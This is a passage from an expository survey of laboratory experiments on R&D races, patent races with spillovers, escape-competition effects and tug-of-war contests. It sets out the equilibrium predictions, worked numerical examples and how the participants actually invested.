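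## A patent race with knowledge spillovers: leaders, laggards and the size of the gap

In Zizzo's races, a laggard could catch up by luck. Kassab and Xie removed luck by making each investment produce a known amount of progress, so a laggard could catch up only by investing more than the leader. They also chose the gap at the start of every race, which let them see how large a lead has to be before the laggard gives up.

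Their game derives from a model by Fudenberg and colleagues in which two firms choose in each period between standing still, a slow pace and a fast pace, and see each other's choices only afterwards. Halmenschlager (2006), in *Spillovers and Absorptive Capacity in a Patent Race*, added absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to learn from its rivals' research. A firm that does no research cannot use what others find, so knowledge spills over only when both firms are doing research. Halmenschlager concluded that this makes the leader ease off, gives the laggard a better chance of catching up, and tends to speed up innovation.

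### The rules

The first player to reach 16 points wins 20 units of experimental currency, worth 5 Canadian dollars. In each round, both players simultaneously invest 0, 1 or 2 points, at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8 units. If both invest something, each gets one extra point, which represents the spillover. If both pass 16 in the same round, the one with more points wins, and players with equal totals share the prize. The race ends without a winner if both players invest nothing for three rounds in a row.

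Both players get the extra point or neither does, so it never changes the gap. A laggard who invests 1 therefore cannot gain on a leader who also invests 1, and even gives the leader a free point.

### Why a lead of two should settle the race

Suppose the leader is one point ahead. If the laggard were sure to quit, the leader would invest only 1. But then the laggard could invest 2 and draw level, which is worth more than it costs. If the leader were sure to invest 2, the laggard could not catch up and would quit, and the leader would again prefer to invest 1. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so both players have to randomise, the leader between 1 and 2 and the laggard between 0 and 2.

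The odds are those that make each player indifferent between the two options. Take a leader with 1 point and a laggard with none. If the leader invests 1 and the laggard 2, the spillover takes both to 3 points, with 13 to go. Racing at full speed from there takes five more rounds and costs each player 4, so each can expect 10 − 4 = 6. The laggard is indifferent between quitting and paying 0.8 for a chance at this position if the leader invests 1 with a probability of 0.8/6, or 13 per cent, and 2 the rest of the time. The laggard should challenge even less often, about one time in twenty, because the leader would lose so much by being caught that even a small risk is enough to keep its investment high.

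Being one point behind is therefore worth nothing on average, since quitting is one of the laggard's two equally good options. A laggard two points behind a leader who invests 1 can at best pay 0.8 to get within one point. Because that position is worth nothing, the laggard should quit. The leader then has no rival and should invest 1 each round until the finish, because gaining two points costs 0.4 over two rounds but 0.8 in a single round.

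Tied players should both invest 2 because a player who invests less risks falling one point behind and losing the full value of the tie.

The two-point threshold depends on how much ground a laggard can make up before the leader can react. Fudenberg and colleagues showed that if firms observe each other twice as often, and can do half as much in between, the laggard quits at half the gap. As the delay shrinks towards zero, any lead is enough to make the laggard quit. A larger prize makes rivals who are level or one point apart compete harder, but a laggard two points behind still quits.

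### Two races worked through

If both players start with nothing and follow the equilibrium, each invests 2 and gains 3 points each round. They finish together after six rounds, with 18 points each. Each has spent 4.8 and receives half the prize, for a profit of 5.2 each and 10.4 combined.

The cheapest way to reach 16 points is for one player to invest 1 in each of 16 rounds while the other invests nothing. This costs 3.2 and leaves 16.8 for the pair. If both players invest 1, they advance twice as fast at twice the cost per round, so the total cost is the same. In equilibrium, the pair forgoes 6.4 of the 16.8, or 38 per cent.

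If one player starts 2 points ahead, the laggard should invest nothing from the first round. The leader should invest 1 per round for 14 rounds, spending 2.8 and earning 17.2. No other way of finishing the race costs less, so the predicted waste is zero. A small head start should therefore turn a wasteful race into an efficient one, but also make it last more than twice as long.

### How participants responded to the gap

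The participants played 470 races in all. Each played five long races and five short ones. In the long races, both players started at 0 or one had a head start of 2 or 4 points. The short races had the same gaps, but both players started with 8 more points. Half the sessions began with the long races and half with the short ones. Participants who had a head start in one race had an equal handicap in another, so those who tended to spend heavily were no more likely than others to start ahead.

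Participants who started ahead won about 95 per cent of the time. This fits the prediction but is a weak test of it, because in a game without luck the leader also wins if both players invest the maximum throughout. The win rate therefore doesn't show whether laggards gave up.

In the long races, participants invested an average of 1.65 points a round when tied, 1.47 when ahead and 0.84 when behind. In the short races, the averages were 1.76, 1.54 and 0.96. This is the predicted order. Leaders invested more than laggards overall, whereas Zizzo's leaders did so only when the laggards were far behind. But except in rounds with a gap of one, the predicted levels were 2 points when tied, 1 when ahead and 0 when behind, so leaders and laggards overinvested while tied participants underinvested. Tied participants could not have overinvested, because the rules allowed a maximum of 2 points.

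The laggards' behaviour depended strongly on the gap, which the averages do not show. At a gap of two, where they should have quit, laggards invested the maximum 61 per cent of the time and nothing only 21 per cent of the time. At a gap of three, they invested the maximum 47 per cent of the time and nothing 33 per cent. At a gap of four, investing nothing was the most common choice, at 53 per cent, and the maximum had fallen to 31 per cent. Laggards invested nothing 65 per cent of the time at a gap of five, and at least 92 per cent of the time at every larger gap. Over gaps of five or more, they matched the prediction 94 per cent of the time on average.

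Laggards did quit, but at a gap of about four or five points instead of two. The figures for large gaps probably exaggerate how readily they quit. The largest head start was 4 points, so a wider gap could open only after the laggard had invested less than the leader in at least one round. Participants who kept investing tended to keep the gap small, while someone who gave up at the start of a long race could add a dozen zero investments to the data as the gap grew.

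Leaders were slower to change. At a gap of two, they invested the maximum amount 73 per cent of the time, although the equilibrium choice was 1. They did so 44 per cent of the time at a gap of three and 51 per cent at a gap of four. Even at gaps of five or more, they chose the cheap pace only 72 per cent of the time on average.

At a gap of two, the leaders may well have been right to spend more than predicted. Investing 2 instead of 1 costs an extra 0.6 but saves a step worth 0.2 later, for a net cost of 0.4. With a prize of 20, the extra investment is worthwhile if it raises the chance of winning by more than two percentage points. Most laggards at that gap were investing the maximum, so a leader who invested only 1 would often have lost half the lead in one round.

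The laggards' choices are harder to defend. Most leaders at a gap of two also invested the maximum, so a laggard who paid 0.8 to do so usually got no closer. Players who started behind could hope for roughly a one-in-twenty chance of the prize, a chance worth only 1. At gaps of two to four, between 16 and 21 per cent of laggards' choices were investments of 1. These could narrow the gap only if the leader invested nothing, which leaders did no more than 4 per cent of the time.

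Leaders kept investing 2 after the laggard had given up, which laggards' persistence cannot explain. The leaders may have wanted a safety margin, or they may have been bored and wanted to finish sooner. A round took about a minute, and gaining two points in one round rather than over two rounds cost only 0.4 more, or 10 Canadian cents. However, a pair that finished early still had to wait for the others before the next race, so hurrying saved little time.

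### How well the equilibrium predicts choices

Pooling all rounds, Kassab and Xie found that 62.4 per cent of choices matched the equilibrium prediction. A participant choosing at random would match it a third of the time in most positions, so the theory has some predictive power. But two features of the measure make the theory look more accurate than it is.

Long races in which the laggard had quit added many rounds in which the laggard's choice was easy. Kassab and Xie also counted either of the two options in a player's random mix as a match when the gap was one. By this standard, laggards matched the prediction 82 per cent of the time and leaders 97 per cent. A laggard who invested 2 every time would score 100 per cent, even though in equilibrium laggards make that choice only about one time in twenty.

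When participants were tied, 82 per cent of their choices were the predicted maximum. This is the theory's clearest success, but choosing the maximum may not require much strategic reasoning, since someone who simply wants to win would also do so when tied.

The spillover itself had a less certain effect. In equilibrium, investment depends only on the current positions, so whether the players received the extra point in the previous round should make no difference. Kassab and Xie found that participants invested about 0.8 points more after a round with a spillover, controlling for the size of the gap. They interpret this as an incentive effect, in which benefiting from a rival's research encourages a firm to do more of its own.

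That interpretation goes further than the evidence. A spillover happens only when both players invest, so participants who received one were already investing against rivals who were still in the race. People who tend to repeat their previous choice, or to invest when their opponent does, would produce the same correlation even if the extra point had no effect on their decisions. Separating these explanations would require running the same races without the spillover, which Kassab and Xie did not do.

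### Less waste than predicted, and more

Kassab and Xie measured waste by comparing what each pair earned with the most it could have earned. The table shows the average waste as a share of that maximum, with the equilibrium prediction in parentheses.

| Start | Long races | Short races |
|---|---|---|
| Tied | 27.1% (38%) | 14.4% (17%) |
| Head start of 2 | 20.2% (0%) | 10% (0%) |
| Head start of 4 | 13.6% (0%) | 6% (0%) |

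Participants wasted less than predicted when they started level and more than predicted when one had a head start. Imperfect play can explain both results. In a tied race, the equilibrium has both players investing the maximum in every round, which is nearly the most wasteful way to play, so departures from it usually save money. When one player has a head start, the equilibrium is already efficient, so any departure that changes the pair's total earnings must reduce them.

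Participants in a tied race saved money mainly when one of them pulled ahead. If one chose 2 and the other 1, a gap opened, and once it was wide enough the laggard tended to quit and the leader to slow down. A gap was likely to open in a long race. If each player chooses the maximum 82 per cent of the time, independently of the other, the chance that both do so for six rounds running is only about 9 per cent. In the sessions that began with the long races, the winning frequencies imply that only about 13 per cent of long tied races ended in a shared prize, whereas the theory predicts that all of them should.

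Based on the waste figures, pairs that started level in a long race spent about 7.8 on average, less than the predicted 9.6. Pairs that started with a gap of 2 spent about 6.3, more than twice the predicted 2.8. Both averages may be slightly too high, because five of the 470 races had no winner and the lost prize counts as waste. Whether participants overinvest in this game therefore depends on where they start. In the best-of-three lottery contests, where the prediction was never the maximum allowed, participants overspent in every position.

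Waste fell as the initial gap widened in both long and short races, although in short races the drop between gaps of 2 and 4 points was not statistically significant. The gap needed to discourage the laggard was larger than the theory implies, and some waste remained even at 4 points.

### What participants learned

Kassab and Xie report that play moved closer to equilibrium in the second half of the sessions, whether the long or the short races came first. Because participants switched race length at the halfway point, comparing the two halves mixes the effect of experience with that of race length. Comparing races of the same length avoids this, but it compares different groups of participants. The table shows average investment per round.

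| | Long races, played first | Long races, played second | Short races, played first | Short races, played second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard | 1.10 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Leader | 1.58 | 1.36 | 1.47 | 1.62 |
| Tied | 1.63 | 1.68 | 1.67 | 1.85 |

In long races, experienced laggards invested little more than half as much as inexperienced ones, and experienced leaders also invested less. Excluding rounds with a gap of one, the average participant's choices matched the prediction 44 per cent of the time when the long races came first and 68 per cent when they came second.

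The short races show much less learning, with corresponding figures of 50 and 52 per cent. Experienced participants invested more when tied, as the theory predicts, but leaders also invested more, which moved them away from the prediction, and laggards hardly changed. One possible reason is that laggards lose less from a hopeless chase in a short race, so they have less reason to learn to give up. A laggard who starts 2 points behind and invests the maximum to the end loses 4 in a long race but only 1.6 in a short one. It may also be reasonable to expect a leader to make a mistake when only two or three rounds remain, but the data do not show whether participants thought this way.

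### When rivals can cooperate

Tied players in Kassab and Xie's game would both gain from slowing down. If each invested 1 throughout a long race, they would finish together after eight rounds and earn 8.4 each instead of 5.2. But when both have 14 points, a player who switches to investing 2 wins the whole prize instead of half, gaining 10 for an extra cost of 0.6. Both can foresee this, so without a binding agreement the slow pace is not an equilibrium.

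Silipo's experiment, published in 2005, used the race of Fudenberg and colleagues but let players cooperate on research, as firms do in a joint venture. In his model, whether players want to cooperate depends on their relative positions. Firms that start level cooperate at first and proceed at the slow, cheap pace. If they would compete seriously in the market afterwards, they break the agreement in the last stage because each wants the invention for itself. If they could collude in that market too, they cooperate to the end.

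A gap makes cooperation much harder. Firms one step apart cooperate only if racing would lose money and sharing the work saves a lot. Firms further apart never cooperate. A leader who expects the laggard to drop out has little reason to share the prize, because it can have almost all of it alone.

The results from 86 races broadly agreed with the model, though the patterns were less sharp than predicted. According to Kassab and Xie's summary, players who started level were more likely to cooperate than players who did not, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. When the prize was small, cooperation typically broke down near the end. Among pairs that did not cooperate, Silipo found signs that laggards gave up, as the original model predicts.

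## Races with no finish line: entrenched leaders and step-by-step innovation

All the races described so far end when someone reaches the finish and takes the prize. Many technological rivalries have no finish. Two chipmakers, for example, may each bring out a faster chip every year or two, and whichever has the better one earns more until the other overtakes it.

Because a race with no finish line has no last round to work backwards from, theorists look for a set of values, one for each position, that are consistent with one another. The value of being one step ahead, for example, is what the player earns this period plus what they can expect from next period's position, which might be level, one step ahead or two steps ahead. Only the gap between the players matters, because there is no finish line for either to be close to.

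A laboratory session cannot last forever, so experimenters often end the game at random. If there is a 10 per cent chance of stopping after every round, players have nine more rounds ahead of them on average, however many they have already played. The same position is therefore worth as much in round 30 as in round 1.

Races without a finish line also help to interpret Zizzo's 2002 finding that tied participants invested more near the end. If rivals in such a race still invest most when they are close together, progress towards a finish cannot be the reason.

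### Why small changes flip the prediction

Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, ran an endless race with several prizes, in which progress depended partly on luck. In theory, the rivals in such a race may compete indefinitely, or one may get ahead and stay there, an outcome called entrenched leadership, in which the two together spend less on research. Breitmoser and colleagues point out that small changes in the game's parameters determine which outcome theory predicts.

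A small change in the cost of catching up can determine whether a lead lasts, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a laggard is two steps behind and can pay for a 30 per cent chance of getting within one step. Being one step behind is worth 20, and the game continues to the next round with a probability of 90 per cent. An attempt is then worth 0.9 × 0.3 × 20 = 5.4. If it costs 5, the laggard should try in every round, and a two-step lead will probably not last. If it costs 6, the laggard should never try, and the first player to get two steps ahead keeps the lead for the rest of the game. The laggard's expected earnings are nearly the same in both cases.

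The value of being one step behind, 20, also depends on what happens at other positions. If a two-step lead is permanent, a player who is one step ahead has more to gain from a second step and will invest more to get it. That makes being one step behind worth less than 20, so a player who is two steps behind has even less reason to try. A small change in cost can set off a chain of such adjustments.

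The direction of the adjustments can also depend on the size of the gap. In *Two Ways to the Top*, Andrews considers what happens when a second, "crazy" way of innovating becomes cheaper. Laggards who are far behind work harder, but those only slightly behind work less hard, because falling far behind is now less damaging.

*A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) found that firms invest either when they are far enough ahead to secure a lasting lead or when they are behind and want to regain the lead. Even in theory, then, rivals do not generally compete hardest when they are close.

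### What participants did

Participants' strategies varied much less between treatments than the theory predicted. In most treatments, the race drifted towards entrenched leadership. An early version of the paper, *A Test of Perpetual R&D Races* (2006), reports this drift in three of the four treatments, all except a control treatment. Investment was highest when the rivals were close.

The drift towards entrenched leadership only partly supports the theory, which predicted it for some versions of the game but predicted lasting competition for slightly different ones. If people behave in much the same way in all versions, the theory will be right about some of them whether or not it describes how people think.

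The 2006 abstract also reports that participants overinvested on average, though it gives no figure. The abstracts of the 2008 and 2010 versions omit this and instead describe a new theoretical benchmark that allows for mistakes. The two changes may be connected, because average investment can match the new benchmark even if it exceeds what players who make no mistakes would invest. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how investment varies with the gap than about overinvestment.

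### Quantal response equilibrium

In the 2008 version, Breitmoser and colleagues explained the peak in investment with quantal response equilibrium, an idea that the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. They concluded that the peak had little to do with the enjoyment of beating a rival, which people might feel most strongly when the race is close.

In a quantal response equilibrium, players make mistakes, but costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The usual version has a simple formula for the choice between two options, A and B, with expected payoffs a and b:

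chance of choosing A = e^(λa) / (e^(λa) + e^(λb))

The number λ measures how precisely players choose. If λ is zero, they ignore payoffs and pick at random. As λ grows, they become more likely to choose the better option.

Take the laggard from the earlier example, and leave aside the value of any later attempts. If an attempt costs 5, trying yields 5.4 − 5 = 0.4, and giving up yields 0. With λ = 0.5, the chance of trying is

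e^0.2 / (e^0.2 + 1) = 55 per cent.

If the attempt costs 6, trying yields −0.6 and the chance that the laggard tries falls to 43 per cent. A player who never made mistakes would go from always trying to never trying. Larger differences in payoff have a stronger effect. If the attempt cost 1, giving up would forgo 4.4, and the laggard would give up 10 per cent of the time.

This is an equilibrium because players also allow for each other's mistakes. The payoffs in the formula depend on what the opponent is likely to do, and the opponent chooses by the same formula. In the Markov version, players choose this way at every position in the race, and the value of each position reflects the mistakes both players will make later. *Markov Quantal Response Equilibrium and a Homotopy Method* (Eibelshäuser and Poensgen, 2019) proves that such an equilibrium exists for a broad class of games. It also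 shows that as players become more precise, the equilibrium approaches a Markov perfect equilibrium, the standard prediction for players who make no mistakes.

Breitmoser and colleagues found that this version fitted their data "qualitatively and largely quantitatively". It would make behaviour less sensitive to the details of the game, because a small change in cost now causes only a small change in behaviour. It can also produce a peak when rivals are close. The laggard may not give up and the leader may make a mistake, so the value of a position changes gradually with the gap. One more step then tends to matter most when it is likely to decide who leads. Both effects can arise even if players care only about money.

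The result shows that a peak in investment between close rivals is not, by itself, evidence that people enjoy beating each other. It does not prove that the participants cared only about money. Researchers normally choose λ to fit the data, which makes a good fit less impressive than a correct prediction made in advance.

### Changing what level rivals earn

If a step matters most when it decides who leads, tied players' investment should depend on how much better it is to lead than to tie. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues tested this in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (2014) by changing what tied players earned. They ran two experiments in Zurich, with 86 and 118 participants, most of them students.

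In both experiments, pairs of participants climbed a ladder of technology levels. The player who was ahead at the end of a round earned 200 points, worth one Swiss franc in the first experiment, and the laggard earned nothing. If the players were level, their earnings depended on the treatment:

- **No competition.** Each earned 100 points, like two firms that collude and share the profit of a monopoly.
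- **Full competition.** Each earned nothing, like two firms with equally good products that undercut each other until no profit is left.

"Competition" here means how hard firms with equal technology fight over customers. The number of rivals was always two.

Only one player could invest in any round. That player chose an n per cent chance of moving up a step, in multiples of 5 up to 80, and paid 600 × (n/100)² points. A 20 per cent chance cost 24 points and a 40 per cent chance cost 96. Laggards received 30 percentage points free, because copying a technology is easier than inventing it, and could buy up to 50 more.

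The predictions are easiest to see in a game that lasts one round. Under full competition, a level player who succeeds goes from 0 to 200 points, so each extra percentage point of n adds 2 points to expected earnings. The best choice is about 17 per cent, where another percentage point would also cost 2 points. Without competition, success adds 100 points and the best choice falls to about 8 per cent. Competition therefore encourages level players to invest, because it makes a tie less attractive. Aghion and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect.

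For a laggard, by contrast, competition reduces the incentive to invest. Without competition, catching up brings 100 points, and the laggard should also invest enough for about an 8 per cent chance of success. With full competition, catching up brings nothing, so the laggard should not invest. Aghion and colleagues call this the Schumpeterian effect, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that firms innovate for the profits they expect afterwards.

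In a longer game, a laggard who catches up may later take the lead, and competition makes leading more attractive relative to being tied. The laggard should therefore invest something even under full competition. This partly offsets the Schumpeterian effect, and Aghion and colleagues expected the offset to be larger when the game was likely to last longer.

### What level players and laggards invested

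In the first experiment, a lead could not exceed one step, and once a gap opened only the player behind could invest. After each round, the game had a 10 per cent chance of ending under the long horizon and an 80 per cent chance under the short horizon. Everyone played three times under full competition and three times under no competition.

Before each game, participants stated how much they would invest in the first round if they started level and how much if they started behind. The computer then chose the starting position at random. Aghion and colleagues analyzed only these first-round choices, in which the same people chose for both positions. In later rounds, people who tend to invest more are less likely to be behind, so comparing the two positions would partly compare different kinds of people.

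The table shows the average investment, in percentage points of n. These averages are approximate because they are derived from the differences that Aghion and colleagues report in percentage points and in per cent. The figures in parentheses are equilibrium predictions from solving their game for players who maximise expected earnings. Aghion and colleagues tested only the direction of each effect.

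| | Short horizon, no competition | Short horizon, full competition | Long horizon, no competition | Long horizon, full competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 22 (10) | 28 (19) | 29 (17) | 39 (35) |
| Laggard | 25 (10) | 14 (0) | 29 (17) | 23 (5) |

(Aghion and colleagues report that short games lasted 2.2 rounds on average, whereas an 80 per cent chance of stopping implies 1.25. If the game is solved for an average of 2.2 rounds, the short-horizon predictions become 12 and 25 for level players and 12 and 1 for laggards, still below what participants invested.)

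Competition changed investment in the predicted directions. Under full competition, level players invested 28 per cent more when the horizon was short and 35 per cent more when it was long. Laggards invested 42 per cent less when the horizon was short and 20 per cent less when it was long. All four differences were highly significant. But level players were predicted to roughly double their investment in equilibrium, so they responded much less than predicted.

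The table also shows that investment does not always peak when rivals are close. Under full competition, level players invested far more than laggards, just as tied players invested most in Kassab and Xie's race to a finish line. Without competition, level players invested no more than laggards. The theory predicts this because moving from behind to level is then worth the same 100 points as moving from level to ahead. Investment therefore depends on how many more points a lead earns than a tie, and a small gap has no effect of its own.

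### Overinvestment when there is nothing to gain

Participants invested more than predicted in all eight cases. Level players with a long horizon and full competition came closest to the prediction. The laggards with a short horizon and full competition are the most puzzling. They had almost nothing to gain, because catching up earned them nothing in that round and the game would probably end before they could take the lead. Yet they invested enough to have, on average, about a 14 per cent chance of catching up.

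Mistakes alone could explain this overinvestment, without any desire to win. Nobody can invest less than zero, so when the best investment is zero, every mistake is an overinvestment. The mistakes were also cheap, since buying a 15 per cent chance cost 13.5 points, or about 0.07 francs.

The quantal response formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the overinvestment mistakes can explain. The value λ = 0.02 per point was chosen to match the average investment of about 14 by laggards with a short horizon and full competition, so the fit in that case means little. With the same λ, the formula predicts an average of 18 for short-horizon laggards without competition, where participants invested 25. For level players with a short horizon, it predicts 19 without competition and about 25 with full competition, where participants invested 22 and 28. In these three cases, mistakes account for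 more than half of the overinvestment but not all of it, so other motives, such as wanting to be ahead, may also play a part.

### Does a longer horizon protect laggards from discouragement?

Aghion and colleagues predicted that competition would discourage laggards less when the horizon was long. Competition reduced laggards' investment by about 11 percentage points with a short horizon and 6 with a long one. This difference was significant in their main test (p = 0.02) but only marginally so in a regression. They also predicted that competition would affect level players more when the horizon was long. The effect was larger with a long horizon (10 points) than with a short one (6 points), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

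The result for laggards supports the theory less clearly than it seems to. In the equilibrium of the game participants played, competition reduces laggards' investment by 9 percentage points with a short horizon and by 12 with a long one, but the observed reduction was larger with the short horizon. The theory predicts a smaller reduction with the short horizon because laggards then invest little to begin with and cannot go below zero. In proportional terms, it predicts that competition removes nearly all of laggards' investment when the horizon is short and about 70 per cent when it is long. Participants' investment followed this proportional pattern, although both reductions were much smaller than predicted.

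### Fifty rounds on the ladder

The second experiment lasted exactly 50 rounds, and players took turns investing. Leaders could now invest too, and the gap could grow beyond one step. All 59 pairs started level. Aghion and colleagues added an intermediate treatment in which level players earned 50 points each. Every participant played all three treatments with different partners.

They wanted to know how competition affects the share of time that rivals spend level. In their model, if z is the investment of a level player, y that of a laggard and h the laggard's free bonus, the long-run share of time spent apart is

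2z / (2z + y + h).

If level players and laggards each invest 30 and the bonus is 30, the players spend half their time apart. If competition raises level players' investment to 40 and leaves laggards' investment unchanged, the share of time they spend apart rises to 57 per cent. Competition ends ties sooner, and if it also discourages laggards, gaps last longer.

As expected, the share of rounds in which players were level fell by about 10 percentage points from no competition to full competition. Even so, players were at most one step apart in about 80 per cent of observations. Leads stayed small, whereas Breitmoser and colleagues' races mostly drifted towards entrenched leadership. One likely reason is that the laggard had a free 30 per cent chance of moving up. Another is that leading by two steps paid no more per round than leading by one, so a leader's only reason to go further ahead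 was to make the lead safer.

Competition also sped up progress. On average, the leading player in a pair finished at level 11.7 without competition, 12.2 with intermediate competition and 13.5 with full competition. Average investment was about 6 percentage points higher with full competition than with none. Any drop in investment by discouraged laggards was therefore smaller than the increase by other players.

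Laggards one step behind invested most under full competition in the early rounds and most under no competition in the late rounds. This fits the idea that laggards look ahead to taking the lead while there is still time to profit from it. The evidence is weaker than in the first experiment, though, because the players' own earlier choices determined who was behind.

Neither study clearly shows whether leaders ease off. In Aghion and colleagues' first experiment, leaders could not invest at all, and the analysis of their second concentrates on level players and laggards. Breitmoser and colleagues found that investment was highest when rivals were close, so it was lower once a gap had opened. That could be because leaders eased off, laggards became discouraged, or both.

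## The tug-of-war experiment: battles that can undo a lead

In a tug-of-war, as on the ladder, only the gap between the players matters. A marker starts in the middle of a line, and the winner of each round, usually called a battle, pulls it one step towards their own end. No lead could end the ladder game, but in a tug-of-war the first player to get a set margin ahead wins the prize.

Players in a race never lose progress. A player who wins the first battle of a best-of-three contest and loses the second still needs only one more victory. In a tug-of-war with a margin of two, the same player is back at the start and must again get two victories ahead. The best-of-three contest ends after three battles at most, but a tug-of-war has no limit and continues until one player leads by the full margin. If every battle were a coin toss, a tug-of-war with a margin of m would last m² battles on average,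 or four battles for a margin of two and nine for a margin of three.

Konrad and Kovenock (2005), in *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War*, give the example of rival rulers during the Crusades, who captured cities and fortresses from one another and then lost them again. They also have nonviolent conflicts in mind, such as a hiring decision that passes from one committee to the next and sometimes comes back.

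### Why the first battle should settle everything

Suppose two equal players compete for a prize Z with a margin of m, and every battle is an all-pay auction. Both are impatient, so money that arrives one battle later is worth only d times as much to them, where the discount factor d is a little below 1.

Assume for the moment that being level is worth nothing to either player. Then, as in Konrad's race of all-pay auctions, a player who is one step behind gains nothing by drawing level and should invest nothing, and the same is true of a player who is further behind. The leader wins all the remaining battles, also without investing, because Konrad and Kovenock break ties in favor of the player in the better position.

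Whoever wins the first battle therefore collects the prize m − 1 battles later, which makes the win worth Z · d^(m−1). Losing is worth nothing. So the first battle is an ordinary all-pay auction for Z · d^(m−1), and each player invests half of that on average:

Z · d^(m−1) / 2.

Together they spend all that winning is worth, so being level is worth nothing, as assumed.

With a prize of 100, a discount factor of 0.8 and a margin of two, winning the first battle is worth 80 and each player invests 40 on average. With a margin of three, each invests 32 on average. In Konrad and Kovenock's version, the prize arrives one period after the last battle, so the exponent on the discount factor is m instead of m − 1 and the averages are 32 and 25.6. In both versions, the margin matters only because a wider one makes the winner wait longer for the prize.

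The equilibrium also predicts that the contest will last exactly m battles and that nobody will spend anything after the first. If a laggard wins a battle by mistake, the players are level again and should invest as they did at the start, however long they have been fighting.

These predictions depend heavily on the players being exactly equal. Konrad and Kovenock also solved the game for players who value the prize differently. Under the timing in their model, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a margin of two, each player invests 45 on average in the first battle if the prize is worth 100 to both. If it is worth 105 to one of them, that player's average drops to 24 and the other's to 12. The player who values the prize more also fights on after losing the first battle, because being level now has some value for them. If the prize is worth at least 11 per cent more to one player, the other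 does not fight at all.

This is a problem for experimenters because two participants who compete for the same sum of money are not equal if one enjoys winning more. The unequal case doesn't give a precise prediction for the laboratory either, because the theory assumes that players know each other's values, and participants can only guess at them. But it means that a low first investment isn't necessarily a mistake.

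### Battles with an element of luck

In *Tullock Brings Perseverance and Suspense to Tug-of-War*, Karagözoğlu, Sağlam and Turan (2020) find the all-pay version unrealistic because laggards in real conflicts often fight on and sometimes recover. They make each battle a lottery contest instead. In their model, players do not mind waiting, and doubling one's effort quadruples its cost.

In this model, a player who falls behind keeps spending. When winning a prize of 100 requires a two-battle lead, the model predicts that each player spends 7.0 per battle while they are level. Once one player is ahead, the leader spends 8.5 and the laggard 3.4. The laggard wins the next battle 39 per cent of the time and the prize 19 per cent of the time.

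A wider winning margin makes these players spend less in each battle, even though they are perfectly patient, because a single victory counts for less when the other side has more chances to undo it. When they are level, each spends 5.6 with a margin of three, compared with 7.0 with a margin of two.

### What participants did

In *The tug-of-war in the laboratory*, Deck and Sheremeta (2018) report what they describe as the first experiment on the game, which used Konrad and Kovenock's all-pay version. Participants often invested less than predicted in the first battle and more than predicted in later ones, so they did not behave as if the first battle settled everything. Investment also tended to rise as a contest went on.

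Underinvestment at the start is the most unusual of these results, because participants in a single all-pay auction usually invest too much. Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2007) found this in *Less fighting than expected*, as many earlier studies had. So the all-pay rule itself probably did not make Deck and Sheremeta's participants cautious. The prospect of further battles is a more likely reason, especially as Mago and Sheremeta saw the same pattern in their all-pay best-of-three contests.

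The overinvestment in later battles is less informative than it sounds. The theory predicts that neither player will invest whenever one is ahead, so even occasional mistakes would produce some overinvestment, as on the ladder. The result still shows that the discouragement effect was weaker than the theory implies.

Mistakes alone would not make participants invest more in the sixth battle than in the second. But average investment can rise even if no individual invests more. Suppose a player needs a lead of two battles to win, half of all pairs stop investing after the first battle, and in the other half both players invest 30 every time. The pairs that stop investing finish after two battles, so average investment is 15 in the second battle and 30 in the third. To show that individuals escalate, one has to compare the same people at the same gap, for example at the start and again after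 the laggard has drawn level.

If participants do escalate in that comparison, sunk costs are an obvious possible explanation, as they were in Mago and Sheremeta's lottery contests. Their influence can grow more in a tug-of-war, because there is no last round and the amount already spent keeps rising. Participants may also learn that their opponent is willing to fight and decide that small investments are useless. Theorists have found rational reasons to escalate when losing carries an extra penalty, but Konrad and Kovenock's game has no such penalty.

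A short-sighted participant, who thinks only about the next battle, would behave differently. They would invest little in the first battle, because winning it does not end the contest, and more when one victory away from the prize. But they should return to a low investment whenever the players are level again, so short-sightedness can explain a weak start better than escalation.

### Same prediction, different response

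Deck and Sheremeta also compared three ways of making the first battle less valuable: a smaller prize, greater impatience and a wider margin. They chose the changes so that each should reduce investment by the same amount.

The formula for the average investment makes this possible. In the earlier illustration, a prize of 100, a discount factor of 0.8 and a margin of two give an average of 40. Widening the margin to three multiplies the average by another 0.8, which gives 32. Cutting the prize to 80 instead, or lowering the discount factor to 0.64, also gives 32. Nobody is truly impatient in a short session, but an experimenter can create the same incentive, for instance by giving the contest a chance of ending without a winner after every battle.

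The wider margin reduced investment more than either of the other two changes, although participants who cared only about the first battle's equilibrium value would have responded equally to all three. Only the margin changes how far players are from winning. General caution or a fixed pleasure in winning would not easily explain the larger response, because neither depends on the number of battles.

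One explanation is that participants did not expect laggards to give up. Suppose a player thinks both sides will keep fighting, so that every later battle is a coin toss. With a margin of two, winning the first battle then gives a 75 per cent chance of the prize and losing it gives a 25 per cent chance. Ignoring impatience, the battle is worth half the prize, whereas in equilibrium it is worth the whole prize. With a margin of three, the chances are 67 and 33 per cent, and the battle is worth only a third of the prize.

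The table also accounts for impatience. It shows the average first investment when each player invests half of what is at stake, as equal players do in any all-pay auction. The cost of later battles doesn't change what is at stake if both players expect to spend the same amount in each, because the contest should last equally long whoever wins the first battle.

| | Equilibrium | If later battles are coin tosses |
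|---|---|---|
| Prize 100, discount factor 0.8, margin 2 | 40 | 20 |
| Prize cut to 80 | 32 | 16 |
| Discount factor lowered to 0.64 | 32 | 16 |
| Margin widened to 3 | 32 | 9.5 |

A player with these expectations starts by investing well below the equilibrium prediction. The smaller prize and the greater impatience each reduce this investment by a fifth, while the wider margin reduces it by more than half. The belief that the other side will not quit could therefore explain both the low first investments and the strong effect of the margin. This belief would also have been broadly correct, since participants kept investing in later battles.

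Participants may instead hold back because a wide margin looks like a long and tiring contest, without working out any odds. Asking them before the first battle how likely they think a laggard is to recover would help distinguish the two explanations. If expectations are the reason, those who expect more comebacks should invest less at the start.

### More waste or less?

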